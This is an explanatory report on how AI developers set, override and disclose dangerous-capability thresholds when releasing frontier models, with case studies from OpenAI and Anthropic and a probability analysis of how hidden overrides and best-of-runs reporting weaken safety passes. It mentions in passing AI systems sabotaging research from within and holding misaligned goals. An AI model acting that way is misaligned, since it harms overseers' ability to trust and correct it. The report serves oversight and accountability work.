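# Threshold overrides in AI model release decisions: how they are recorded and disclosed, and what they do to a safety evaluation

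## How thresholds are meant to govern a release

Before releasing a new model, the companies that build the most capable AI systems (frontier models) test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Many of them have also written a *safety framework*, a document that sets out in advance how they will respond if the tests find such abilities. In it, a company sets *thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous capability fixed before testing, and attaches a response to each, such as strengthening protections or not releasing the model. Sometimes a company departs from its own rule when it decides on a release, which is called a threshold override.

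METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight of the twelve frameworks had both capability thresholds and conditions under which the company would stop a deployment. Magic, which builds coding models, had only the thresholds, and the Korean internet company Naver had only the stopping conditions. Cohere and NVIDIA had neither, so their frameworks contain no capability threshold to override. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

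*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence that older industries follow. An organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies the risks, analyses them, judges them against those criteria and reduces them until they are acceptable. The criteria come first because a company that waited for a model's score before deciding what counted as too dangerous could easily set the threshold just above that score. Ziosi and colleagues think that safety practice in frontier AI often fits badly with this sequence and may even undermine it.

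### The threat and the threshold

Two documents apply when OpenAI checks a new model for biological weapons risks. The older is the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach. OpenAI was rewriting that framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The newer document is the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

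The process starts with a threat model, a plausible route from something the model can do to a disaster. In this case, people with some technical training but no special expertise use the model to make a known pathogen or chemical agent, making terror attacks more likely and more frequent. OpenAI tracks a danger this closely only if the route is plausible, the ability is measurable, the harm is severe, existing tools could not already cause it, and the damage would be immediate or irreparable. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a far lower bar, with examples that start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

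The threshold comes from the threat model. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means measured against what that person could have done with the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Governance Framework calls this level Tier 2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a comparable threshold, which a model reaches if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

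Each threshold comes with instructions for what to do when a model reaches it. For a model at High in biology, OpenAI requires protections against misuse before external release, as well as security controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run without the company's protections). A model reaches Critical, the level above High, if it could help an expert create a dangerous new agent or could carry out the whole production of a biological threat without human help. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

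### What the tests measure

Developers cannot test directly whether a model has reached the threshold, because that would mean giving it to novices and seeing whether they produce a weapon. They use substitute tests instead. OpenAI uses automated tests that cover five stages of making a biological threat: coming up with the idea, then acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. Some questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work, and other tests check whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order precursor materials online. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, which is a score at which a model *may* have reached the real threshold.

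Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the indicative threshold on a troubleshooting test is 70%, and the new model scores 74%. The score shows that the model is good at answering written questions about why a laboratory procedure went wrong. But whether a novice using the model could grow a pathogen also depends on equipment, manual skill, and whether the novice would notice when the model's advice was wrong. So the score may overstate the danger.

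The score may also understate what the model can do. After the release, users will find better ways to prompt the model and better software to wrap around it, and they may get more out of it than the testers did. OpenAI tries to allow for this by testing at the strongest settings, with a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best supporting software available. Even so, it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A reviewer can't tell from the score whether the overstatement or the understatement is larger. To investigate further, OpenAI uses what it calls deep dives, which involve specialists who try to extract harmful help from the model, laboratory studies, and outside evaluators. The automated tests come first because deep dives are slow and expensive.

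Google DeepMind deals with the gap by leaving a margin. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment, so an alert should come while the model is still some way short of that level. Specialists then assess how close the model is. If they find it far from the dangerous level and the risk acceptable, the company's response may include updating the alert threshold. That's reasonable when an alert comes too early, but it means the threshold can change after a model has crossed it.

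AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, points out that the framework does not describe OpenAI's capability tests in detail. It includes the sentence about novices and known threats but not the 70% (or whatever the figure is), so outsiders who want to know about the tests have to look in the reports on particular models.

### Two senses of "pass"

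A model that passes a dangerous-capability test has done a dangerous task, or a step towards one, that a weapon-maker would want done. Passing is therefore a bad sign, unlike in an ordinary safety test such as a car's brake test, where a pass means the car can go on the road.

In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI uses "passing" in this second sense, to mean succeeding at the tasks. OpenAI writes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". If a model can't manage a preliminary step that any weapon-maker would need, it is very probably below the threshold. If it can manage the step, it may still be below the threshold, since a model may troubleshoot a cell culture well and be of little use for the other steps. Failure is therefore the more informative result, provided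 that the testers tried hard enough to make the model succeed.

In tests of safeguards, "pass" has its ordinary sense, so a misuse filter that passes has blocked what it should block. The same report on a model can contain both kinds of test, which adds to the confusion.

In this report, a model has a *clean pass* if its result fell on the permitted side of the threshold as it stood before the test and nobody overrode anything. A model is *flagged* if its result reached the threshold. With the threshold at 70%, the model that scored 74% is flagged, and one that scored 62% would have a clean pass, even though it completed fewer of the tasks.

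### Who turns a score into a finding

The flag does not settle whether the model has reached High. At OpenAI, the scores go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. OpenAI lists three things the group can do next: find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not if the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, or ask for a deep dive. Read strictly, this means the group can either find that the model at 74% has crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive. But the list describes what the group *can* do, and the finding rests on more than the scores.

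In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes the test levels as "pre-determined", but it decides whether a threshold has been reached only after testing. That decision takes in the test results and "also reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how sound the tests were.

There is a decent case for not letting test results alone decide a release. Questions may have leaked into the training data, or the grading may be faulty, and a company that tied itself to a broken test would keep making bad decisions. Judgment can also make a company more cautious. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On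 1 September, after more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. As far as OpenAI's account shows, no single score decided the matter on either date. OpenAI also reports in the Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they were, because it could not rule this out.

The same latitude can also favour release. The advisory group could look at a score of 74% against a line of 70%, decide that the test exaggerates the model's capability, and find the model below High. The group may well be right, but outsiders can't tell an honest correction of a bad test from a convenient excuse unless the company publishes the line, the score, and its reasons for setting the score aside. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

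### Safeguards and the risk that remains

If the group finds that the model has reached High, the next step is to assess what would prevent someone from misusing it. OpenAI staff do this in a second document, the Safeguards Report. They list the ways the planned release could lead to the harm and match each to a protection, with evidence of how well the protection works and an estimate of the remaining risk. For a biology-capable model, the protections might be training to refuse dangerous requests (tested against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model out of refusing), monitoring that catches a malicious user in time, or limiting access to people the company trusts. OpenAI also sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so a release has to meet a second set of thresholds, which a company can also override.

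The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Its recommendation goes to the company's leadership, which decides.

The decision depends on *residual risk*, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, which is never zero. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures have reduced it. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may release the model and records its justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The framework does not put a number on "acceptable". Google DeepMind lists factors it may weigh: how well the safeguards work, whether the release goes to a few testers or to everyone, how often people have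 tried this kind of misuse before, and what similarly capable public models already let people do. For a model at one of its critical levels, it also asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough. These considerations are sensible, but outsiders would find them much harder to check than whether a score crosses a threshold.

Then the company releases the model or holds it back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model needs before it can move from sandboxed research to use by employees, and again before it goes to the public. It also names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company has held back because there wasn't enough time to meet its safety standards.

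### What reaches the public

Most of this happens inside the company. The developer then releases the model and a *model report*, which describes its safety tests and its reasons for the release. OpenAI writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the models its governance framework covers, and publishes details at launch in a system card. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to disclose, for major releases, the scope of the testing, the evaluations in each category, its reasoning for the decision, and any other decisive factors, though it may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic, another large developer, publishes periodic reports that each cover several models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section near the front on changes to its own rules, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological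 and chemical weapons.

A *threshold override* is a release decision that differs from the one called for by the threshold as written before anyone knew the result. The public sees only the released model and the report, and a model released despite a flag can look the same as one that was never flagged, so outsiders depend on the company to tell them whether it overrode the threshold.

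## What counts as an override

A company that openly releases a model in violation of its own threshold has clearly overridden it. But the company could also release the same model by changing the threshold a week earlier or deciding that the evaluation was flawed, and its staff may sincerely believe they followed the rules. Counting overrides therefore requires a criterion that doesn't depend on what the company calls its decision.

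A release decision counts as an override if the rule, exactly as it stood on the day before anyone at the company knew the evaluation result, would have led to a different decision.

A company must also count as having known a result if it had good reason to expect it. Developers test early versions of a model during training, so a company whose half-trained model scores 66% in March can reasonably estimate what the finished model will score in May. If it raises a 70% threshold in April, it is acting on the result it expects, even though no one has run the final test. The relevant threshold is therefore the one in force the day before the March score came in.

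A decision to set aside the rule counts as an override whatever the motive, because outsiders were relying on the rule. It counts even if the decision is right and whoever made it had better evidence than the people who wrote the rule.

### Six forms

A hypothetical company uses the troubleshooting test with its 70% threshold and requires any model that reaches the threshold to have a working misuse filter before the public can use it.

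In the simplest case, the model scores 74% and the company releases it without the filter, perhaps because a competitor launched a similar model that morning and the chief executive thinks another will make little difference. This is *release despite a flagged result*, and anyone who can see both the score and the rule will recognise it.

A *moved threshold* is harder to spot. After seeing the 74% score, the company raises the threshold to 80%, then writes in its model report that the model scored 74% against a threshold of 80%. Both numbers are accurate, but a reader learns much less from this pass than from a pass against the original threshold. The company can also move a threshold without changing any numbers. If it had defined the threshold in words, as meaningful help to novices, it could redefine a novice as someone who has never taken a biology course.

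The company can also leave the threshold unchanged and alter how it selects or interprets the results. Suppose its testers run the test three times and get 74%, 71% and 68%, and the company reports only the 68%. If the rule specified the average of three runs, the result is 71% and the model needs the filter. If the rule didn't mention reruns, the day-before test has no clear answer, which is a good reason to fix the number of runs in advance. The company might instead discard the 74% because it suspects a grading fault, or keep the score and decide that the questions only tested trivia.

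Sometimes a company doesn't apply the rule to a model because it *declares the model outside the rule's scope*. If the framework covers only new models, for example, the company might call the 74% model an update to last year's. In this case, the day-before test applies to the definition of a covered model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one the company had fully assessed. It defined this as a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. Under a definition like that, a company can't take a model out of scope by calling it an update.

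A company can also override a rule by *releasing a model before the required tests finish*. Suppose the rule requires two weeks of attempts to jailbreak the filter, and the company launches on day nine. Even if the testers finish five days later and report that the filter held, the release still counts as an override, because the required testing was incomplete at launch.

Finally, the company may accept that its model is flagged but *fall short on the safeguard*. It could waive the filter for large business customers, or count the filter as finished when it blocks dangerous requests in English but not in Portuguese. Half-built safeguards cause more argument than waived ones because the company can say it met the requirement. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this by allowing interim measures only if they gave "the same level of assurance" as the full standard, so a temporary filter had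 to be as good as the final one.

### Decisions that only look like overrides

Many rules call for judgment. If the invented company's rule had sent every model at 70% or above to a panel of biologists, and the panel had found the 74% model harmless, releasing it would not have been an override. It would have been an override if the company had released the model before the panel reported, or if the chief executive had reversed the panel's decision when the rule made that decision final.

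Using an exception written into the rule is not an override if the developer meets the exception's conditions. A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), call this an "escape clause" and conclude that it made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic would have complied with the policy if it had used the clause openly and met its conditions, but not if it had lowered its safeguards without making the case to the government.

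Correcting a faulty test is harder to classify, because the rule as it stood the day before included that test. Treating a broken test as having produced no result resolves the difficulty. The rule then requires a new result, so a company that repairs the test and runs it again is following the rule, while one that discards the 74% and releases the model without a new result is overriding it.

Anthropic has disclosed a borderline case. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, posted on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it replaced the placeholder tasks specified for testing a model's autonomy. On one reading of the policy, it had to update the policy before doing so. Anthropic believed that the new tests were stronger, and it rewrote the policy to remove the ambiguity. That looks like an honest correction, but an outsider would want the model's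 score on the old tasks, which Anthropic doesn't give there.

Companies also revise their entire frameworks for reasons that have little to do with any one model, as Anthropic did on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led that work, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. But being able to change a rule later doesn't determine what it requires now, and a general revision can include a change to a threshold.

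Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund describe how Version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and dropped the commitment to produce the written case. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold, while conceding that crossing it was getting harder to rule out with confidence. The revision changed nothing for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic judged it under the old policy and published a report on its sabotage risks anyway. The revision could still matter for the next model, and an outsider would have to apply both thresholds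 to find out whether it did.

An outsider can start to tell these cases apart by checking the dates, which are easy to get but are often weak evidence. Anthropic lists new versions of its policy on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed on 8 July. When a company revises its policy that often, any change is likely to fall near some model's test results.

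The stated reason is better evidence, especially if it would hold whatever the model had scored. For example, an answer key with mistakes is wrong for every model. A claim that the threshold was too strict is weaker when the company reaches that conclusion just after a model has crossed the threshold.

When a company changes a test after a bad result, the most important question is whether it would have made the same change after a good one. Nobody can observe this directly, but there may be evidence that it would have. Someone may have proposed the change in writing before the score came in, or the company may have rescored its older models with the corrected test. It may also have fixed faults that made its models look safer than they were. A company that finds faults only in the tests its models fail deserves suspicion.

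### Anthropic's insider amendment

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model needed a package of safeguards called the ASL-3 Standard if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The package covered both misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic narrowed the safeguards against theft eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, on 22 May 2025.

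Anthropic narrowed its commitment on insider threats in a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 2.1, in force since 31 March, it had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2 it promised controls against "basic insider risk", meaning the risk from insiders with no access to systems that process model weights. It excluded anyone who had standing access to those systems or could request temporary access. Anthropic called these people "sophisticated" insiders but defined them by access rather than skill, so an ordinary engineer with the right login would count. The standard's main list of covered attackers still included "internal employees".

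Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It was worried about a weapons scenario in which large numbers of people used an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak (one that broadly defeats the safeguards) was more likely to cause than theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the model made little difference to that risk. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could automate entry-level AI research, where Anthropic was mainly concerned about AI systems sabotaging work from within, which doesn't require theft.

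Critics found this unconvincing. They argued that a stolen model can spread, so theft could also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. A model that can automate research is worth stealing for that reason alone, and the thief might be a less careful developer. Criminal groups, which the standard still covered, often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision", but critics couldn't tell how big it was because Anthropic hadn't said how many employees had the kind of access it was now excluding.

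Defenders replied that the danger at this level of capability came mainly from individuals and small terrorist groups. They also said that people with authorised access are hard to guard against anyway, and that a company has commercial reasons to keep that group small and well vetted. The two sides later disagreed about whether "insiders" included staff at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. Under Anthropic's policy for such disputes, where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, and try to clarify the wording in the next update.

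Most of that debate is about whether the new wording is sensible. For the day-before test, what matters is whether Anthropic's security on 22 May would have satisfied the old wording. If so, Anthropic would have released Opus 4 anyway and the amendment changed no decision. If not, the old policy called for interim measures that gave the same assurance or, failing that, for deleting the model's weights. Releasing the model without doing either would have been an override by moved threshold. Anthropic doesn't say in the changelog which was the case.

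Anthropic's amendment seems somewhat more likely than not to be a moved threshold, but that is an inference from timing. Eight days before launch, the company must have had a good idea of what its security could withstand. If that security had comfortably met the old wording, Anthropic would have had little need to loosen it the week before its first use. Its reasons don't weaken the inference much, because they rest on nothing it learned in May, and it could have given them when it revised the policy on 31 March. The change could also be innocent, since people often discover which parts of a standard are pointless only when they have to implement it, and Williams and Freund note Karnofsky's account of how much effort ASL-3 took. Anthropic did publish the amendment, with its reasons, before the release, but it didn't say whether its security already met the old wording, which would have answered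 the question.

### Treating ChatGPT agent as High

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can use outside applications and a computer terminal to carry out tasks. OpenAI treated the launch as High for biology, although it wrote in the system card, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold. This is a *precautionary classification*, in which a company treats a model as having reached a threshold before tests have shown that it has.

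Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent included refusing prompts that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised the classification as a model for other developers. An independent analysis, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, reports that the new system did about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, yet this was the first time that OpenAI's argument for safety depended on its safeguards. Since OpenAI classified models with similar scores differently, it was either stricter than the evidence required in July or too relaxed before.

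Whether adding safeguards without proof of danger departs from a company's rule depends on what the rule requires when a model's capabilities are uncertain. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well short of it. A company with that rule is complying when it adds safeguards without proof of danger. OpenAI defined High by what a model *can* do, so it went beyond the threshold as written when it applied the High safeguards without finding that the model had that capability.

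There are reasonable objections to logging cautious decisions alongside overrides. Staff may make fewer cautious decisions if each one is recorded as a departure from the rules. A company could also pad the log with them, so that one release without a required safeguard is hard to notice among nine launches with more protection than required.

But if the log omits cautious decisions, outsiders can't tell what standard the company applies in practice. The *GPT-5* system card records that OpenAI classified gpt-5-thinking the same way and for the same reason. After a few such cases, "we couldn't rule it out" has become the company's working standard. If the company then releases a model without the safeguards when it can't rule out that the model meets the threshold, it has loosened its practice without changing the written threshold. Only a log that includes the earlier cautious decisions would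 reveal this.

Cautious departures from a threshold rule belong in the same record as overrides, but they should be marked as cautious and left out of the override rate. That rate counts only the cases in which a company released a model without the response that a flagged result required, so extra caution can't improve it.

Once a company has classified a model as a precaution, the safeguards should bind it as if tests had shown the danger. Otherwise it could take credit for the classification and then waive whatever proved inconvenient. This applies to Claude Opus 4. In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic says that it "proactively decided" to launch the model under ASL-3, and that its policy allowed a higher standard than it was sure it needed. It also reported that Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some substitute tests of weapons-related skills. A company can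 override even a standard it volunteered for, because Anthropic told the public that the model met ASL-3, and how much protection that meant depended partly on a footnote it had just narrowed.

### Rules that leave nothing to override

Outsiders can argue about both of these cases because they can compare the decision with a written text. But if a company's whole rule is "we will release a model only if our leadership judges the risk acceptable", the leadership can approve a model whether it scores 74% or 94%. Neither release would count as an override under the day-before test, because the rule called for whatever the leadership decided. The company could break the rule only by releasing a model that its own leaders considered too dangerous, and outsiders would need a leaked memo to find out.

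That company can truthfully report that it has never overridden its rule, but it can't show that it has kept the rule, because no score or release would have looked like a breach. Its record is therefore less informative than that of a company with precise thresholds and two admitted overrides.

Real frameworks combine fixed requirements with judgment, and the balance can shift. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It had sensible reasons. Fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too strict, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The drawback was that a bad score on one test no longer broke the rule by itself, because staff could explain it within their case.

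The 2026 rewrite drew the same complaint on a larger scale. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the new policy as built on flexibility and open to change at any time, and concludes that "the central principle is trust". Williams and Freund are more favourable, since they would rather a company admit its constraints than retain promises it won't keep. They have a point about honesty, but firm requirements can also change what a company does. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* announcement, Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous content.

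A company can rely on its own judgment and still give outsiders something to check. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's staff had to write up their case, and the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had to share their decision with the board before going ahead. Whether that document existed on release day is a matter of fact. For models that needed ASL-3, the company also had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the deployed system was still within the accepted range of risk. If later evidence fell outside that range and the company changed nothing, the day-before test could be applied again.

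## How an undisclosed override changes what a pass means

The chance that a model is dangerous despite a reported pass on its safety tests depends on how good the tests are and on what the company does with the models they flag. If the company sometimes releases flagged models without the required response and reports them as passes, the reported passes are a mixture of models that passed and models that were flagged. Elementary probability is enough to work out how much riskier this mixture is than the models that passed.

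In an invented example, 10 of 100 models are hazardous, meaning they have the dangerous ability and should not be released without the required safeguards. The other 90 are acceptable. The test flags 80% of the hazardous models (8) and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable ones (9), for a total of 17. The remaining 83 get clean passes, and 2 of them are hazardous. A model with a clean pass therefore has a 2.4% chance of being hazardous, down from 10% before the test.

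Suppose the company releases 30% of its flagged models anyway, without the safeguards, and doesn't disclose it. On average, that adds 2.4 hazardous models and 2.7 acceptable ones. The public then sees 88.1 passes, of which 4.4 (5.0%) are hazardous, so a pass from this company only halves the risk.

The same sum works for any test. Let p be the share of models that are hazardous before testing. Let s be the chance that the test flags a hazardous model and f the chance that it flags an acceptable one. Finally, let a and b be the override rates for flagged models that are hazardous and acceptable respectively. Among the models released as passes, the hazardous share is then

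p(1 − s + sa) / [p(1 − s + sa) + (1 − p)(1 − f + fb)]

The part before the slash counts the hazardous models that reach the public, either because the test missed them (1 − s) or because the test caught them and the company overrode the flag (sa). The part in square brackets adds the acceptable models, which get out by the same two routes. If the company overrides flags without regard to which models are hazardous, a and b are equal, and the example comes out like this:

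| Share of flags overridden | Models released as passes | Hazardous models among them | Hazardous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83 | 2 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 84.7 | 2.8 | 3.3% |
| 30% | 88.1 | 4.4 | 5.0% |
| 60% | 93.2 | 6.8 | 7.3% |
| 100% | 100 | 10 | 10% |

This algebra comes from Ioannidis (2005), who used it in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* to estimate how many published findings are true. His formula gives the same 5.0% if you replace "finding" with "pass" and "true" with "acceptable". His bias term corresponds to the override rate. It is the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as one anyway. In his example, a search for genes linked to schizophrenia, a bias of 10% cuts the chance that a reported link is real from 12 in 10,000 to 4.4 in 10,000.

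Goodman and Greenland (2007), replying under the same title, objected that his proof was partly circular, because his model limited in advance how much any study could count as evidence. The 5.0% deserves similar suspicion, because nobody knows s or f for a real dangerous-capability test, and measuring them would require knowing which models are truly hazardous. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since indiscriminate overrides always raise the hazardous share as long as the test flags hazardous models more often than acceptable ones.

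If the company names the models it overrode, readers can assess them separately from the clean passes. Each of the 83 clean passes has a 2.4% chance of being hazardous, while each of the roughly 5 overridden models has a 47% chance, since 8 of the 17 flagged models were hazardous. The 5.0% average is about twice the risk for a clean pass and about a tenth of the risk for an overridden model.

If developers disclosed their overrides, a government team with time to examine five models this year would know which five to pick. Disclosure alone would not make any model safer, because the same 4.4 hazardous models are on the market either way.

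### Reruns and moved thresholds

A company can make its passes this unreliable without releasing any model that its report shows as flagged. Suppose it runs the test three times on each model and reports only the most favourable result, which is still a genuine score. Each run has an 80% chance of flagging a hazardous model, so if the runs are independent, all three flag it only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The company therefore has at least one reassuring result to publish for 49% of hazardous models, against 20% with a single run. Acceptable models nearly always pass. The public sees about 95 passes, of which 5.1% are for hazardous models, so reporting the best of three runs is slightly worse than overriding 30% of flags.

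The 49% is an upper limit because real reruns use the same questions and grader, and a model that knows the answers in one run will mostly know them in the next. If every rerun gave the same result, the figure would stay at 20%, so the true figure for three runs is between 20% and 49%.

Rerunning a test is good practice if the company decides beforehand how to combine the results. If the runs are independent and a model is flagged when at least two of three runs flag it, only 10.4% of hazardous models pass, and the hazardous share of released models falls to 1.2%. Three runs contain more information than one, but if the company publishes only the best of them, readers learn less than they would from a single run.

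AI companies have picked their best results before, on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models based on users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could test several versions of a model there in private and publish the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private versions in the real ranking and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical. Picking the luckiest of several runs works the same way whether a company wants a high score or a low one, though the study doesn't bear directly on safety tests.

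Moving the threshold can make a pass uninformative. If a company always raises the threshold above whatever the model scored, every model passes, hazardous or not. A model that has passed is then exactly as likely to be hazardous as an untested one, as the bottom row of the table shows. Readers who don't know about this practice would still believe the 2.4% figure. Publishing the score helps if readers know that the threshold changed and can find the old one for comparison.

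Readers may well not know that a company has changed its safety commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and checked each material change against the company's own account of what it had revised. The eight revisions it traced that came with an account contained 392 material changes. For 252 of them (64%), a reader of the account could not have told that the particular commitment had changed, or in which direction. This was true of 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. The accounts mentioned the general class of commitment in 134 of the 252 cases and left out the other 118 (30% of all the changes) completely.

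One of the changes was to a Google DeepMind threshold, which had defined a dangerous level of AI-driven research partly by the example of a doubling in the pace of progress. The company dropped the number in the next version, and its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Zhu also found nine framework files that companies had replaced under the same web address or version label. Two of the replacements made material changes, so two readers could have different rules under the same name.

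These counts are less reliable than they look because language models did much of the coding, no second person coded the changes independently, and the coders often disagreed about whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part. Zhu also draws no conclusion about motive. Most of the changes have no known connection to a test result, so the 64% does not measure how often companies move a threshold because a model crossed it. But it suggests a company could do so without most readers noticing.

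### Passes from companies that never override

Hidden overrides also harm the companies that don't make them. Suppose that half of all companies never override a flag, the other half secretly override 30% of theirs, and outsiders can't tell which is which. For every 100 models tested at each kind of company, the public sees 171.1 passes, of which 6.4 are for hazardous models. Outsiders should therefore assume a 3.7% chance that any model that passed is hazardous, even though the chance is only 2.4% at companies that never override.

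A company that keeps its rule can't prove it by announcing that it never overrides, because a company that does override can publish the same sentence. Outsiders can't tell from the number of releases either. A company that tests ten models would release 8.3 of them on average without overrides and 8.8 with them, and no one could detect that difference in a few years of launches. So a company that follows its rule accepts delays and adds safeguards but gets no more credit than a competitor that overrides. This makes the rule hard to defend inside the company when a launch date is close.

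Earlier passes lose value as well. If a company made no overrides in 2025 and overrode 30% of its flags in 2026, its reports for the two years could use identical wording even though the chance of a hazardous model had doubled. If a journalist then uncovered one of the 2026 overrides, readers would have to trust every earlier pass less, because they wouldn't know when the practice began. If the company had disclosed its overrides from the start, readers would have had to trust only that one model less.

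Changing a threshold also makes comparisons between models misleading. Suppose one model scored 68% on a dangerous task, below the threshold of 70%, and its successor scored 74% after the company had raised the threshold to 80%. The successor seems to have passed more comfortably, by six points instead of two, although it is more capable at the task.

Researchers can wrongly blame the test for releases caused by hidden overrides. Suppose they later learn which released models were hazardous and take every pass at face value. In the example with 30% hidden overrides, 4.4 of the 10 hazardous models reached the public, so the test appears to have missed 44% of them. It actually missed 20%, and the company released the other 24% by overriding failed results. Researchers who didn't know this might reasonably conclude that the test needed replacing.

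### Overrides by people who know better

So far we have assumed that the company overrides flags blindly. A company would object that its staff may know things the score doesn't capture, such as that test questions had leaked into the training data. Ioannidis assumed that bias falls equally on true and false claims because researchers typically can't know which are which, but a company's biologists might sometimes be able to tell.

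Suppose they can, and the company overrides only 10% of flagged hazardous models but 60% of flagged acceptable ones. It then releases 0.8 more hazardous models and 5.4 more acceptable ones than it would without overrides. The hazardous share of its passes is 3.1%, well below the 5.0% from blind overrides but above the 2.4% without overrides. Among the overridden models, the hazardous share is 13%.

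For overridden models to be as safe as clean passes, the experts would have to be extremely good at telling which flagged models are acceptable. The clean passes contain 2 hazardous models and 81 acceptable ones. The overridden group contains 8a hazardous models and 9b acceptable ones, where a and b are the shares of flagged hazardous and flagged acceptable models that the company overrides. The two groups have the same ratio of hazardous to acceptable models only when b is 36 times a. A company that overrides 60% of its flagged acceptable models could then override only one in 60 of the flagged hazardous ones. In general, b/a must equal s(1 − f) / f(1 − s), where s is the share of hazardous models that the test flags and f is the share of acceptable models that it flags. This ratio depends only on how well the test tells the two kinds apart, not on how common hazardous models are. The better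 the test, the more the experts need to know to justify overriding its warning.

The comparison is more favourable to the experts if the test is poor. With a test that flags 60% of hazardous models and 30% of acceptable ones, the ratio falls from 36 to 3.5, which competent experts might well achieve. But 6.0% of clean passes are then hazardous, so the experts look good partly because the standard is lower.

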